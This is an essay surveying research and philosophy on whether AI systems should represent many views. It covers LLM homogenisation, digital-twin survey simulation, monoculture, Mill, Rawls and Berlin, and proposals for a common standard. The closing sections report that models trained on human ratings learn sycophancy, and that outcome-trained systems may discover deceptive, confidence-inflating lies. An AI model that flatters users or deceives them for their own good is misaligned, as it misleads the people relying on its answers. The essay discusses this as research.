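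Noise of this kind doesn't explain why 21 models all lean the same way. On these two scales, the models reproduced neither the spread of people's preferences nor the average, since the average person was close to balanced. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

A bias in a model's replies can also distort the data developers use to correct that bias. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, but they can't choose one if the model offers only secular replies. Of the sets of four replies sampled in the ordinary way, only 15% included a traditional reply and 30% included a survival-oriented one. Asking a model to write four replies with diverse values raised these figures to 60% and 53%, so the models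 can express the missing values but don't by default.

Models that grade replies have a related weakness. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each reply in a set, and found that reward models and AI judges matched people's ratings less well where individual tastes diverged, even when the replies had similar overall quality.

### Simulated people

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested how well GPT-4.1 could stand in for individual survey respondents. They created a *digital twin* of each participant by giving the model that person's answers to more than 500 questions. In 19 new studies, on topics from privacy to politics, 1,784 people and their twins then answered the same questions. The twins' answers varied less than the people's, with a smaller standard deviation on 154 of the 164 outcomes measured.

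The twins also captured little of what made each person different. Their answers had an average correlation of 0.20 with those of the people they modeled. Peng and colleagues scored accuracy from 0 to 1 by how close each answer came to the person's own.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None (the model's own default) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
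| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Giving the model hundreds of a person's answers made it no more accurate, within the margin of error, than giving it 14 demographic facts, but it did help the model rank people. If one person rates a feeling 2 out of 7 and another rates it 4, a model with only their demographics might predict 3 for both, while one with the full data might predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, but only the second pair shows which person feels it more. Switching to GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro didn't solve the problem.

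Some loss of variety is what good prediction of individuals looks like when the predictor knows little about them. Suppose the twins' average is right and their answers have a correlation of 0.2 with people's. If people's standard deviation is 1 and the twins' is $s$, the expected squared error is

$$1 + s^2 - 0.4s.$$

The error is lowest at $s = 0.2$, where it is 0.96. Twins that varied as much as people would have $s = 1$ and an error of 1.6, two-thirds higher. A company that wants the best guess about each customer should therefore accept twins that vary less than people do, but a researcher who pools the twins to study a population should not, because the pool would show far more agreement than exists. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) explains that studies using simulated respondents usually assume each one is a random draw from the people who fit its description.

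Other recent studies show the same pattern of reasonable averages and too little spread. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), researchers registered their predictions before running the real survey. The simulated respondents' average answers ranked 22 questions in roughly the right order (a correlation of 0.71), but the simulated respondents agreed with each other more than people did. *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025) found that digital twins' answers about trust in health care clustered near the centre. The averages were also wrong on some questions, where the twins expressed much less distrust than people did.

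If a model's outputs vary slightly less than human behaviour, most of the extreme cases can disappear. *Beyond Averages* (2026) tested models against unpublished data from a 2010 experiment in which Koreans bought instant noodles under 12 kinds of promotion. The models reproduced fairly well which choices each promotion favoured, but failed to reproduce how much the quantities varied, especially at the extremes. A shop that relied on them could badly misjudge its heaviest buyers.

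Giving a model more information about each person can increase the variety it reproduces. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), simulated people built from individuals' survey answers varied more than those built from demographics on all four scales of attitudes to retirement. However, the results from the digital twins show that even hundreds of answers per person may not be enough to reproduce the full range of human variety.

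A simulated population can also have the wrong combinations of opinions. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites research in which simulated philosophers' views on different questions were more strongly correlated than real philosophers' views. A simulated person's answer to one question then predicts their other answers too well, and people with unusual mixtures of views disappear even if the answers to each question vary as much as real people's do.

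### Stereotypes of groups

A model can show too little variety within groups and too much between them. The simulations in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* predicted that Black respondents would keep their windows open for a shorter time than white respondents, but the real difference was small and in the opposite direction. The simulations also predicted almost no difference between city and county residents, but city residents kept their windows open longer.

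In *Large language models that replace human participants*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested this with free-text answers from 3,200 people in the United States. They asked members of 16 groups, defined by race, gender, age or disability, questions such as what it is like to be a woman in America today. They also asked outsiders to answer as they imagined a member would, and gave four models the same task. The models' answers can therefore be compared with those of both members and outsiders.

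On questions about identity, the models' answers were often closer to the outsiders' imitations than to group members' own answers. This was true in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 of 24 for non-binary people and 23 of 24 for white people. The figure for white people may be so high because white Americans seldom mention their race and others write much of the text that does. Asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border, as if blindness were the main influence on that person's politics. The effect largely disappeared when the models judged whether a message was toxic.

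The answers were also less varied than people's for nearly every model, group and measure. When Wang and colleagues sorted answers into five categories, 100 replies from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three. Models that answered as non-binary people often described the difficulty of having their pronouns ignored, while non-binary participants pointed out that not everyone in the group uses the same pronouns. Raising GPT-4's temperature made its text incoherent before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

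The four models date from 2023, so these figures are out of date. Wang and colleagues expected the problem to last, partly because they thought the usual training loss discourages variety by rewarding a model for producing the most likely text. This explanation is weak because the loss is lowest when the model matches the full distribution of the text. Their stronger explanation is that web text rarely states who wrote it, so a phrase like "a blind person" more often marks text about the group than text by its members. A model could match that text perfectly and still portray the group as outsiders see it.

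Preference training such as RLHF favours the majority's answer, which could explain much of the loss of variety. *Answering the persona, not the person* cites evidence that RLHF reduces variety but cautions that this doesn't prove RLHF caused the narrow spread in the models it tested.

Peng and colleagues' digital twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. A researcher who replaced human participants with such twins would lose the most information about people at the political and religious extremes, and about poorer and less educated people, who are often hard to reach with surveys.

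### Facts about the world

Variety matters for information as well as opinions, since a chatbot can leave out facts that a reader would have found elsewhere. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) gave 27 systems 200 versions of a request, such as one for an essay, on each of 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop. They split the 1.7 million replies into 70 million separate claims, grouped claims that meant the same thing, and calculated the effective number of claims for each topic. This measure ignores style and isn't meant to capture values. As a baseline, they used the claims on the first 40 pages Google returned for each topic.

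Every system produced less variety than Google search. GPT-5, the most varied, had an average effective number of 2,621 claims per topic, compared with 3,110 for Google, so the search results were 18.7% more varied. (The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) wrongly says GPT-5 was 18.7% less varied; the correct figure is 15.7%.) The true gap may be larger, because the method tends to undercount the variety in the search results.

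Among models released between late 2022 and 2025, newer versions generally produced more varied claims than older ones, with Qwen as the exception. GPT-5 and Gemma 3 made the largest gains over their predecessors. This goes against the common view that models' variety is stuck or shrinking. It is still consistent with the finding that newer models write similar metaphors, since a model can learn to mention more facts about the Berlin Wall and still compare time to a river.

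Giving a system passages from web pages before it answered, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation*, raised the estimated effective number of claims from about 940 to 1,600. The increase was larger for topics about the United States than for those about most other countries, probably because the researchers searched from the US and found more varied pages on American topics. For five of eight countries, models' answers about local people and events overlapped significantly more with English Wikipedia than with Wikipedia in the local language. The requests were in English, so this result may not hold for requests in other languages.

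Larger models produced less varied claims than smaller ones. Wright and colleagues suspect that larger models memorise more and so repeat the same material. Smaller models may also make more mistakes, which would raise their measured variety because false claims count as much as true ones. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that variety needs to be weighed against accuracy. The comparison with Google has the same problem, since some of the extra claims on web pages may be wrong.

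The comparison also describes what the public as a whole sees. One person could well learn less from a single web page than from a single chatbot reply. The loss of variety appears across many people, who would read different pages after a search but get much the same facts from a chatbot.

### What people write with AI

If people copy or adapt what models produce, human writing could become more uniform too. A study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, summarised in Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), examined more than 880,000 texts, including Reddit stories, news articles, academic papers and political speeches, using earlier writing of the same kinds as a baseline. Variability in style dropped sharply when ChatGPT appeared, and the language kept getting less complex where people used AI more. The timing alone can't prove that ChatGPT was responsible, but the link with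 the amount of AI use makes other explanations less likely.

The researchers also had language models edit texts by people who had completed a questionnaire about their personal traits. This time they compared the edited texts with the originals, so the editing must have caused any change. After editing, the writers' traits were harder to infer from their words, even though the overall meaning hadn't changed. People who want privacy or a more formal style may welcome this, but it is a loss for anyone who wants to sound like themselves. The researchers also warn that it could hide clues to a writer's mental health.

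*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies and found that ideas are also more alike among people who use AI than among people who work without it. The studies mostly measured similarity of meaning. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the average effect as 0.334 standard deviations, which is small. If similarity scores follow a normal curve, the average piece made with AI resembles other people's work more than 63% of pieces made without AI do.

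The two findings are compatible because people use AI in different ways. Someone who asks a model to polish a finished essay keeps their own argument, but a person who asks for a topic may get the same one as thousands of others. De Rooij and Biskjaer found the strongest effect in tasks with a defined problem to solve, such as how to improve public transport, and a weaker effect in very open tasks, such as listing uses for a paperclip.

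Individual work can improve even as the collection becomes less varied. Someone who gets a good idea from a chatbot instead of a dull one of their own is better off, though less so if everyone else gets the same idea. De Rooij and Biskjaer therefore don't regard their result as evidence that AI makes people less creative. Dolan reports that they also found the loss of variety outside the laboratory and in people's later work without AI. Both findings rest on few studies. The second matters more if it holds up, because people couldn't restore the variety just by no longer using AI.

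The spread of AI writing also makes human variety harder to measure. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three requests as a baseline for the models, but suspected that AI had written most of the submissions and left them out.

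## Arguments for representing many views

Current models produce less variety than people do, but this is a fault only if the missing variety was worth having. Training a model to be more accurate and less toxic also narrows the range of its likely replies, and *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) accepts that this narrowing is not a problem in itself. People who want AI systems to represent many views therefore need a reason, and they have offered at least five, which concern knowledge, legitimacy, the nature of value, the variety of society as a whole, and usefulness to individual users. These reasons support different designs, and none clearly requires distributional pluralism, in which a model expresses each view in proportion to its share of the population.

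### Opinions that may be true

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave four grounds for letting people express any opinion:

1. The opinion may be true, and anyone who silences it assumes that they can't be wrong.
2. Even a false opinion often contains part of the truth, which the prevailing opinion lacks.
3. If nobody contests a true opinion, most people hold it as a prejudice and don't understand the reasons for it.
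4. In time, they also lose sight of what it means, and it stops affecting how they live.

If Mill is right, people who rely on an AI system for information should be able to learn from it about opinions that most people reject. He thought that opposing opinions most often each contain part of the truth. He believed that educated people in the eighteenth century, who admired civilisation, were nearer the truth than Rousseau, but that Rousseau supplied truths they had left out about the worth of a simple life. Similarly, the 10% who chose tax cuts in the inequality survey could be wrong about the best measure but right about a drawback of the others that their supporters overlook.

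Mill worried about more than censorship. He thought the "quiet suppression of half" of the truth was worse than open conflict between its parts, and that each side needs advocates whom people listen to. When a chatbot leaves out an opinion, those who hold it can still publish it, but someone who gets most of their information from that chatbot may never hear it.

Mill also expected the number of undisputed truths to grow as knowledge improved, so his argument is no reason to present a flat Earth as a serious possibility. Even for settled truths, he wanted teachers to make students feel the difficulties as if "a dissentient champion" were pressing them. A model with steerable pluralism can play that part for a student who asks for the best case against their own belief. An Overton reply suits most other users because they read it as bystanders, and Mill thought that debate often hardens partisans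 and mainly benefits calmer bystanders.

John Stuart Mill thought that, on an open question, the opinion in the minority at a given time and place had the better claim to encouragement because it represented neglected interests. His argument counts against having a model express views in proportion to how many people hold them. A model that gave a view held by 10% of people in 10% of its replies would continue to neglect those interests.

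Disagreement among raters can also carry information, and Sorensen and colleagues object to treating it as noise. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which groups performed better when they included varied perspectives, even if their members were less accurate on average. For numerical estimates, the reason is an identity. If $n$ people give estimates $x_i$ with mean $\bar x$, and the true value is $t$, then

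$$(\bar x - t)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - t)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)^2.$$

The squared error of a group's mean estimate equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates. Suppose the true value is 120. Three people who guess 80, 100 and 150 have an average squared error of 967, but their mean is 110, which is 10 off. Three people who guess 100, 102 and 104 have a lower average squared error of 327, but their mean is 18 off because they all guess too low.

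Varied judgements are worth collecting when a question has a true answer, because averaging them can cancel out their errors. A user who asks for a figure of this kind may be better served by the mean than by a list of guesses. This reasoning applies to a dispute about values only if the dispute also has a true answer.

### Power over people who disagree

Rawls argued from reasonable disagreement instead of possible error. As *Artificial Persons* (2026) explains, he asked what conception of justice could support a just and stable society whose citizens remain "profoundly divided by reasonable religious, philosophical, and moral doctrines". Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, applied the idea to AI. The argument runs roughly as follows:

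1. Free and equal people hold conflicting but reasonable beliefs about how to live, and evidence and reasoning alone are unlikely to bring them to agree.
2. Building a powerful AI system around one moral doctrine imposes that doctrine on people who reasonably reject it.
3. Nobody should impose a doctrine in this way if there is a fair way to choose principles that people with different beliefs can accept.
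4. Developers should therefore look for such principles instead of building in the doctrine they believe to be true.

The case for representing many views holds even if a company has discovered the true moral theory. The company would still have no reliable way of convincing everyone else, and Gabriel warns that encoding the theory in powerful technology could lead to domination.

Rawls was writing about the state, which can imprison people, so his argument may apply less to a chatbot, which people can stop using. How much this matters depends on where people use the system. They can easily switch chatbots, but not away from software that a school, hospital or welfare office has adopted. Gabriel lists education, health care and welfare among the public functions that AI may take on. Switching also achieves little if the alternatives lean the same way, as all 21 models that Zhang and colleagues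 tested did.

A more serious gap is that the conclusion forbids imposing one view but doesn't require presenting many. A chatbot that gave only facts and declined to discuss moral doctrines would satisfy it. To show that AI systems should present many views, the argument needs a further premise, such as that people need help thinking about contested questions. With that premise, it supports Overton replies on public controversies and steerable replies for people who want help within their own tradition. It gives no special weight to popular doctrines, because a doctrine doesn't become more reasonable when more people adopt it, and building the majority's doctrine into an AI system would still impose it on everyone else.

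One way Gabriel considers to find acceptable principles is an *overlapping consensus*, in which people endorse the same principle for different reasons. A Muslim who believes God forbids lying and an atheist who believes lies do harm could both want an AI system that doesn't deceive them. Such agreement can be superficial. Gabriel cites a review of 84 sets of AI principles that found convergence on five, including justice and transparency, but large differences in what people meant by them.

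Another is Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or their place in society. Someone choosing how a chatbot should answer the inequality question wouldn't know whether they belonged to the 55% who want a higher minimum wage or the 10% who want tax cuts. They would have reason to reject a chatbot that always gave the majority's answer, and little reason to prefer one that picked a group's answer at random, weighted by group size, because most people would still hear only one view.

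### Goods without a common scale

The British philosopher Isaiah Berlin defended *value pluralism*, the view that there are several ultimate values, such as liberty, equality, mercy and justice, and that they can conflict. The opposing view, *monism*, holds that all values reduce to one, such as happiness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin*, he also seems to have held that values are *incommensurable*, meaning that they have no "common currency" for comparing their importance in the abstract. A weighted average needs such a currency to set the weights. If values are incommensurable, no average of people's values, and no single score for an AI system's reply, can be the correct one.

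Suppose that a treatment would prevent one death among 100 patients but leave 20 others with lasting pain. A system that gives every patient the same advice, whether for or against the treatment, applies a single judgment about whether one death is worse than 20 cases of lasting pain. Better medical evidence could change these numbers, but it couldn't settle how much pain is as bad as a death. A survey couldn't settle that either, because finding that 70% of patients would accept the treatment shows what they would choose, not which choice is correct for the other 30%.

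Value pluralism differs from relativism, which Berlin understood as treating moral differences like differences of taste. In *Isaiah Berlin on pluralism*, Berlin (1998) denied that choosing between kindness and concentration camps is like choosing whether to take milk in coffee. He believed that human values are objective and finite in number ("let us say 74, or perhaps 122, or 26"), and that a person with enough imagination can understand why others pursue values they don't share. He didn't think that understanding a view meant approving of it. He thought he could see how false beliefs might lead someone to Nazism, but he also thought people had to fight it.

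Writing on AI sometimes blurs the distinction between pluralism and relativism. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* defines pluralism as the view that several things are good in themselves, and adds that pluralism recognises values as culturally relative. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) states that moral pluralism does not entail relativism. A developer who confuses the two might think that a system that respects many values must accept every value anyone holds.

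A poll can't prove value pluralism by finding disagreement or refute it by finding unanimity. Two people who care only about happiness can disagree about which policy produces more of it, and one person can be torn between a career and a sick parent without disagreeing with anyone. Gabriel's argument requires only reasonable disagreement, so it doesn't depend on Berlin being right about values.

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that incommensurable goods, which share no unit of measurement, can still be compared. People choose between such goods every day, and most can judge that saving a life matters more than sparing someone a mild headache. Her argument answers critics who say that value pluralism makes rational choice impossible. But it also weakens the case against a single answer, since an AI system could compare options by judgement, as people do, and reach a reasonable recommendation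 without a formula.

The remaining argument concerns hard cases. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that reasons often leave several options eligible, and that a person then chooses among them. If so, the patient who has to live with the pain or the risk has a better claim to choose than the software does. Raz's account is less convincing when the choice affects others, because choosing without further reasons then looks arbitrary.

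*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that keeping values separate inside an AI system only postpones the problem of weighing them against each other. The system can discard any option that another beats on one value and at least equals on the rest, but several usually remain. To pick one, it must apply a hidden weighting, break the tie arbitrarily or ask a person. Asking a person about each decision doesn't scale, according to the paper. This is a real difficulty for a system that makes thousands of decisions on its own, but a much smaller one for a chatbot, whose user is already there to ask.

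Value pluralism mainly supports Overton replies that explain what a user would give up by choosing each option, and steerable replies that follow the user's stated priorities. Pluralists also point out that people can reasonably regret what they gave up even when they chose well, which is a reason for a reply to describe that loss instead of presenting the recommended option as best in every way.

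### When everyone uses the same system

Unlike the previous arguments, this one depends on a system having very many users. Societies correct their mistakes partly by comparing them with alternatives that some people have preserved. If one system gives very many people the same answers, fewer of them will learn about the alternatives, and later generations may lack the knowledge to notice an error. *Narrowing the Horizon* uses the term *knowledge collapse* for a progressive narrowing of the information available to people.

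*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes *interpretive lock-in*, in which an early reading of an ambiguous concept becomes the default. If every major chatbot adopted one definition of fair pay, people would find it harder to see what was wrong with it because they would seldom come across another.

Critics call dependence on one system *algorithmic monoculture*. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) with the formal result that a shared scoring rule can look best to each organisation and still make society worse off, because everyone who uses it fails on the same cases. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all ten reject about one good applicant in ten million. If they share software that makes only a quarter as many mistakes, all ten reject one good applicant in 20.

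That calculation makes human judgement look better than it is, because employers with the same prejudice reject the same people, so their mistakes are not independent. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) doubts that monoculture raises the risk of such exclusion, and warns against a quick analogy with agriculture, where one disease can ruin a uniform crop. It finds an informational objection more compelling. One informational disadvantage is that ten employers using the same software cannot compare their recruits with those chosen by other methods to discover whether the software is failing.

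Uniformity can also be harmless or even good. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that whether models agree "too much" depends on the baseline. Two models that are both good at arithmetic, for example, should agree. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) uses a mathematical model of writers who adapt their style to AI. In this model, conformity is useful standardisation if distinctiveness has no value. If distinctiveness does have value, writers who each choose what suits them can end up far more alike than is best for the group. The argument for representing many views is therefore much stronger for political ideas than for spelling.

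The best remedy may be many different models, each of which could be narrow, rather than one pluralistic model. Hodel and West (2025) provide evidence for this in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*. They divided a fixed set of training data among varying numbers of models, then trained the models on their own output for ten rounds. More diverse sets of models performed better in the long run, and the best level of diversity rose with the number of rounds. A single dominant chatbot that gave everyone the same Overton reply would expose them to several views, but with the same framing and omissions.

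A model that matches each view's share of the population may still lose rare views. If it learns from a random sample of a million texts, a view that appears in one text in a million has a 37% chance of being left out. When later models learn from what earlier ones wrote, a view that has disappeared doesn't come back. A developer who wanted to keep alternatives available so that mistakes could be corrected later would give rare views more weight than their share of the population.

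### What people say they want

The most practical argument is that people have different needs, so a system that can adapt serves more people than one that gives everyone the same answer. Sorensen and colleagues point out that a model that can't be steered away from one outlook isn't very useful to people who don't share it. This is an argument for steerable pluralism. Once a user's needs are clear, it doesn't matter how many other people share them.

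*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) examined how 1,500 people in 75 countries said an AI system should behave. Participants wrote a few sentences in their own words, and a researcher recorded which values they mentioned. The table shows how many took each position on six of these values.

| Behaviour | Want it | Mixed | Oppose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being truthful | 729 | 0 | 0 |
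| Adapting to the user or situation | 183 | 3 | 17 |
| Offering varied viewpoints or respecting all cultures | 155 | 0 | 1 |
| Behaving like a human | 131 | 22 | 76 |
| Having guardrails | 106 | 18 | 38 |
| Influencing users or showing bias | 12 | 5 | 265 |

Truthfulness was the only value that at least a quarter of participants asked for, and they disagreed about what it meant. Some wanted to hear all sides, some wanted expert consensus or peer-reviewed science, and others wanted unpopular truths without "political correctness". Many participants also attached conditions to their requests, such as no abusive language unless a user asks for it. Such requests are better met by a cautious default that users can change than by one fixed style.

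Only about 10% of participants asked for varied viewpoints, but others may also want them, since the answers averaged 40 words and so show what came to mind first. The participants were English-speaking online workers, and two people who coded the same answers agreed only moderately (0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The clearest result is that few participants want AI to sway them. This supports balance, though a model can avoid pushing a view without covering every view.

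A popular request can still be unwise. Gabriel notes that people sometimes want things that harm them, want to control how others live, or want too little because hardship has led them to expect little. A system that learned only from patients' past choices might offer less care to those who had never been able to get much. Supporters of customisation can reply that a model can adapt its language, level of detail and priorities to a user without changing the facts, and can ask what someone needs instead of inferring it from what they have put up with.

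### Abortion, surgery and dinner

The legitimacy argument is strongest when someone asks a chatbot whether abortion is wrong. Reasonable people have long disagreed, often for religious reasons, and a company has no authority to settle the matter for millions of users. An Overton reply would describe the main positions, including those that permit abortion only up to some stage of pregnancy or only for certain reasons. A Catholic who asks what their church teaches needs a steerable reply. Someone who asks where to find a clinic wants practical information rather than a survey of views.

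Value pluralism is a less neutral basis for a chatbot's reply about abortion than it seems. A reply based on it would describe abortion as a conflict between two real values, a woman's control over her body and the life of the foetus, with no fixed ranking. Many people on both sides think one of these plainly overrides the other, so a chatbot that presented this description as the truth would be taking a position in the dispute.

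Matching the population would be even worse. A user who crossed a border might become more or less likely to hear that abortion is wrong, although neither the arguments nor the user's situation had changed.

Value pluralism is more useful in the medical case, where for every 100 patients a treatment prevents one death and leaves 20 people in lasting pain. The patient needs to know the harms of each option and to be able to say which matter more. If specialists also disagree about the figures, Mill's argument supports explaining both readings of the evidence and how well supported each is. It doesn't support recommending a herbal remedy in 30% of replies because 30% of the public believe in it. The monoculture argument also applies, though less obviously. If every doctor followed one system that always recommended the treatment, researchers would have few untreated patients for comparison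 if the recommendation turned out to be a mistake.

For a dinner recommendation, usefulness is almost the only argument that matters. A vegetarian with 20 minutes and no oven wants one dish they can make, and an Overton reply that covered every cuisine would be a nuisance. A model that sampled from the public's favourite dishes without accounting for the user's needs would serve anyone with unusual needs poorly. If 90% of favourites contained meat, it would suggest meat to a vegetarian nine times out of ten. Scale matters a little, since a chatbot that sent everyone in a city to the same restaurant would fill it. Spreading people over several good restaurants would fix that, and the right proportions would depend on the number of tables as well as taste.

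### Choices that come before any method

Each of these answers depended on someone having already decided which views were reasonable and whose views counted. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, distinguishes *first-order* choices, about which account of values a system uses and how to define and measure those values, from *second-order* choices, about who has the authority to make the first-order choices and by what process.

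In a talk from the same year, *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, Kasirzadeh listed some of the first-order choices developers face: what they mean by values, which population to ask, how to measure the answers and how to resolve conflicts between them. One company might ask American users which of two replies is more helpful, while another might ask citizens of 20 countries to write principles, and both could call the result pluralistic. Even three options for each choice would give 81 possible designs. Kasirzadeh found that many projects were not based on any theory of value pluralism and picked among the options somewhat randomly, relying on unstated assumptions about legitimacy.

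One danger is "pluralistic value-washing", Kasirzadeh's term for superficial variety that hides a single set of values. For example, a chatbot might let users choose its tone and language but take the same side on every moral question whatever they chose. Including more people doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Value pluralism and AI value alignment* argues that even projects that look beyond their developers' values can fall short of democratic legitimacy.

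Kasirzadeh also concludes that no single implementation of value pluralism is correct, and that trying to make everyone adopt pluralism as a universal good contradicts pluralism. This is a fair warning against imposing one method everywhere, but it doesn't imply that all methods are equally good, just as Berlin's pluralism doesn't imply that all values are equally good. A harder problem is that second-order choices lead to a regress, because somebody must also choose the process that decides who has authority. Kasirzadeh proposes "value cards" that would record how a system handles each choice. People could use a published card to identify decisions they object to, though publishing it wouldn't make those decisions legitimate.

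Even a small technical setting can be a choice of this kind. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that developers could identify reasonable answers by setting a minimum level of public support. In the inequality survey, a threshold of 5% would keep all four measures in an Overton reply, while a threshold of 12% would remove the tax cuts that 10% of respondents prefer. Neither the survey nor the definition of Overton pluralism determines which threshold is right.

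## Arguments for a common standard and for excluding some views

Requiring a minimum level of public support keeps rare views out of a chatbot's replies, but it lets in every popular view, including mistakes and prejudices. Supporters of a common standard think an AI system should judge some answers on their merits, however many people give them. Their case is clearest for questions that have a true answer, because much of the variation in people's answers to such questions is error.

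### When everyone is estimating the same thing

A crowd's mean estimate benefits from varied guesses, because its squared error equals the average squared error of the individual guesses minus their variance. Suppose a jar holds 100 sweets and four people guess 70, 90, 120 and 140. Their mean of 105 is closer than any of the four guesses. The average squared error is 750 and the variance is 725, so the mean's squared error is 25.

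To see why this always works, split each person's error into two parts, where $x_i$ is the guess, $\bar x$ is the mean guess and $t$ is the truth:

$$x_i - t = (x_i - \bar x) + (\bar x - t).$$

Squaring both sides and averaging over the group shows that the average squared error equals the variance of the guesses plus the squared error of the mean. The cross term disappears because deviations from the mean add up to zero. The mean's squared error therefore can't exceed the average squared error of the individual guesses, and the two are equal only if everyone makes the same guess. A model that repeated one of the four guesses at random, as distributional pluralism requires, would have an expected squared error of 750, 30 times that of the mean.

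Averaging cancels only the errors that differ from person to person. If all four guesses had been 60 lower, the variance would still be 725, but the mean would be 45 and its squared error 3,025. Majority votes have the same weakness. If 101 people are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but that falls to about 2% if each person is right only 40% of the time.

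Public errors often lean one way. Kazeev and Phan (2026), who argue for a common standard in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, cite surveys in which the median respondent in rich countries underestimated the share of the world's children who are vaccinated. An AI system that reported the public's average estimate would repeat that mistake. The standard for factual questions is therefore the truth, and averaging people's answers is only one way to estimate it.

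A question of values may have no true answer $t$. The five people who wanted minimum wages of 10, 10, 14, 16 and 50 dollars weren't estimating anything, so their mean of 20 doesn't correct anyone's error. The arithmetic still holds for any number substituted for $t$. The mean's squared error is 36 if that number is 14 and 900 if it is 50, but the five answers don't show which number to use. If the five disagree partly because they expect different effects on employment, averaging their forecasts could give a better estimate of those effects, but they might still disagree about how many lost jobs a higher wage is worth.

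### Popular views that are false or cruel

About 30% of adults worldwide believe that parents must use physical punishment to raise a child properly, according to UNICEF figures that Kazeev and Phan cite. If a million parents asked a model with distributional pluralism how to discipline a child, it would advise about 300,000 of them to use physical punishment, even though this harms children's development and mental health.

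Modelling the average person doesn't avoid the problem. In some countries, most adults hold this belief, so a system that gave the local majority's answer would always give the harmful advice. A system that modelled the full range of views would at least include the opposing view.

A view's popularity can be evidence for it if people reach the view independently from what they have observed, like the guesses about the jar. It is much weaker evidence if people hold the view because their parents did. Kazeev and Phan write that a system that faithfully reproduced each group's most common view of gender roles or of outsiders "gives bias a menu" rather than abolishing it.

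Some of their evidence is weaker than they suggest. In discussing majority values that an AI system shouldn't adopt, they mention that 68% of Europeans think bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. People can believe this and still detest the practice. They also cite a better example from the World Values Survey, in which fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe at work is never justifiable.

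The objection applies to advice but not to prediction, since a sociologist studying how many people approve of wife-beating needs the true figure. Pluralists mostly accept limits on advice too. Sorensen and colleagues, for example, allow safety restrictions and the exclusion of hateful replies. Kazeev and Phan complain that the field treats such limits as secondary. They argue that the limits should come first and rule out a great many preferences that people actually have.

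### A floor under pluralism

Kazeev and Phan propose a *floor*, a set of standards that no group's preferences may override. It has four parts, each with a check that doesn't depend on people's preferences.

| Requirement | What developers would check it against | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Results, such as whether a business survives | Praising a plan that will fail |
| Accuracy | Calibration tests and forecasting scores | Echoing a user's false belief about vaccines |
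| Honesty | The model's own internal probabilities | Sounding surer than those probabilities warrant |
| Lawfulness | Whether rules apply predictably and to everyone | Helping a user arrange a bribe |

The system's objective is competence, which means solving the user's actual problem as well as it can. The other three are constraints on how it may do so. Suppose an honest reply to a patient scores 6 for its results, and a reassuring lie scores 9 because patients who hear it take their medicine more reliably. Deducting 2 points for dishonesty in training would still leave the lie ahead, 7 to 6, whereas a constraint would rule out the lie whatever its score.

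Inflated confidence can help people stick to a treatment or train for a marathon, so Kazeev and Phan expect a system trained only on outcomes to discover lies that inflate it. They therefore make honesty a constraint. They regard benevolent deception, which deceives people for their own good, as the mirror image of flattery, which deceives them to win approval. A system may still choose what to emphasize and when to say it, as an honest doctor does. If no useful reply satisfies all the constraints, the system can refuse.

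Pluralism applies only once a system meets the minimum common standard. If someone asks "Is this contract enforceable?" without naming a country, the system should guess the right one or ask. Systems should also adapt to genuine trade-offs, such as growth against conservation, or a person's own career against duties to parents. Kazeev and Phan recommend Overton pluralism for these trade-offs, so they would presumably want a reply to the inequality question to set out all four measures.

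The floor is somewhat flexible, since its strictness depends partly on what users will tolerate. Kazeev and Phan allow a model to draft a persuasive sales pitch because users would abandon an assistant that scolded them for asking, but they don't allow it to invent a customer's testimonial. They call absolute integrity utopian and settle for a standard deliberately above that of the surrounding society.

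### What raters reward

The main evidence against relying on people's preferences comes from flattery, which AI researchers call *sycophancy*. People say they want accurate answers, and truthfulness was the most common request in Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's study. But Kazeev and Phan argue that when people rate replies, they reward agreement more consistently than correction, especially if the correction threatens their identity or status. Raters who lack expertise also judge by fluency, confidence and length, so training on their ratings can produce a legal answer that sounds right to them but that a lawyer would reject.

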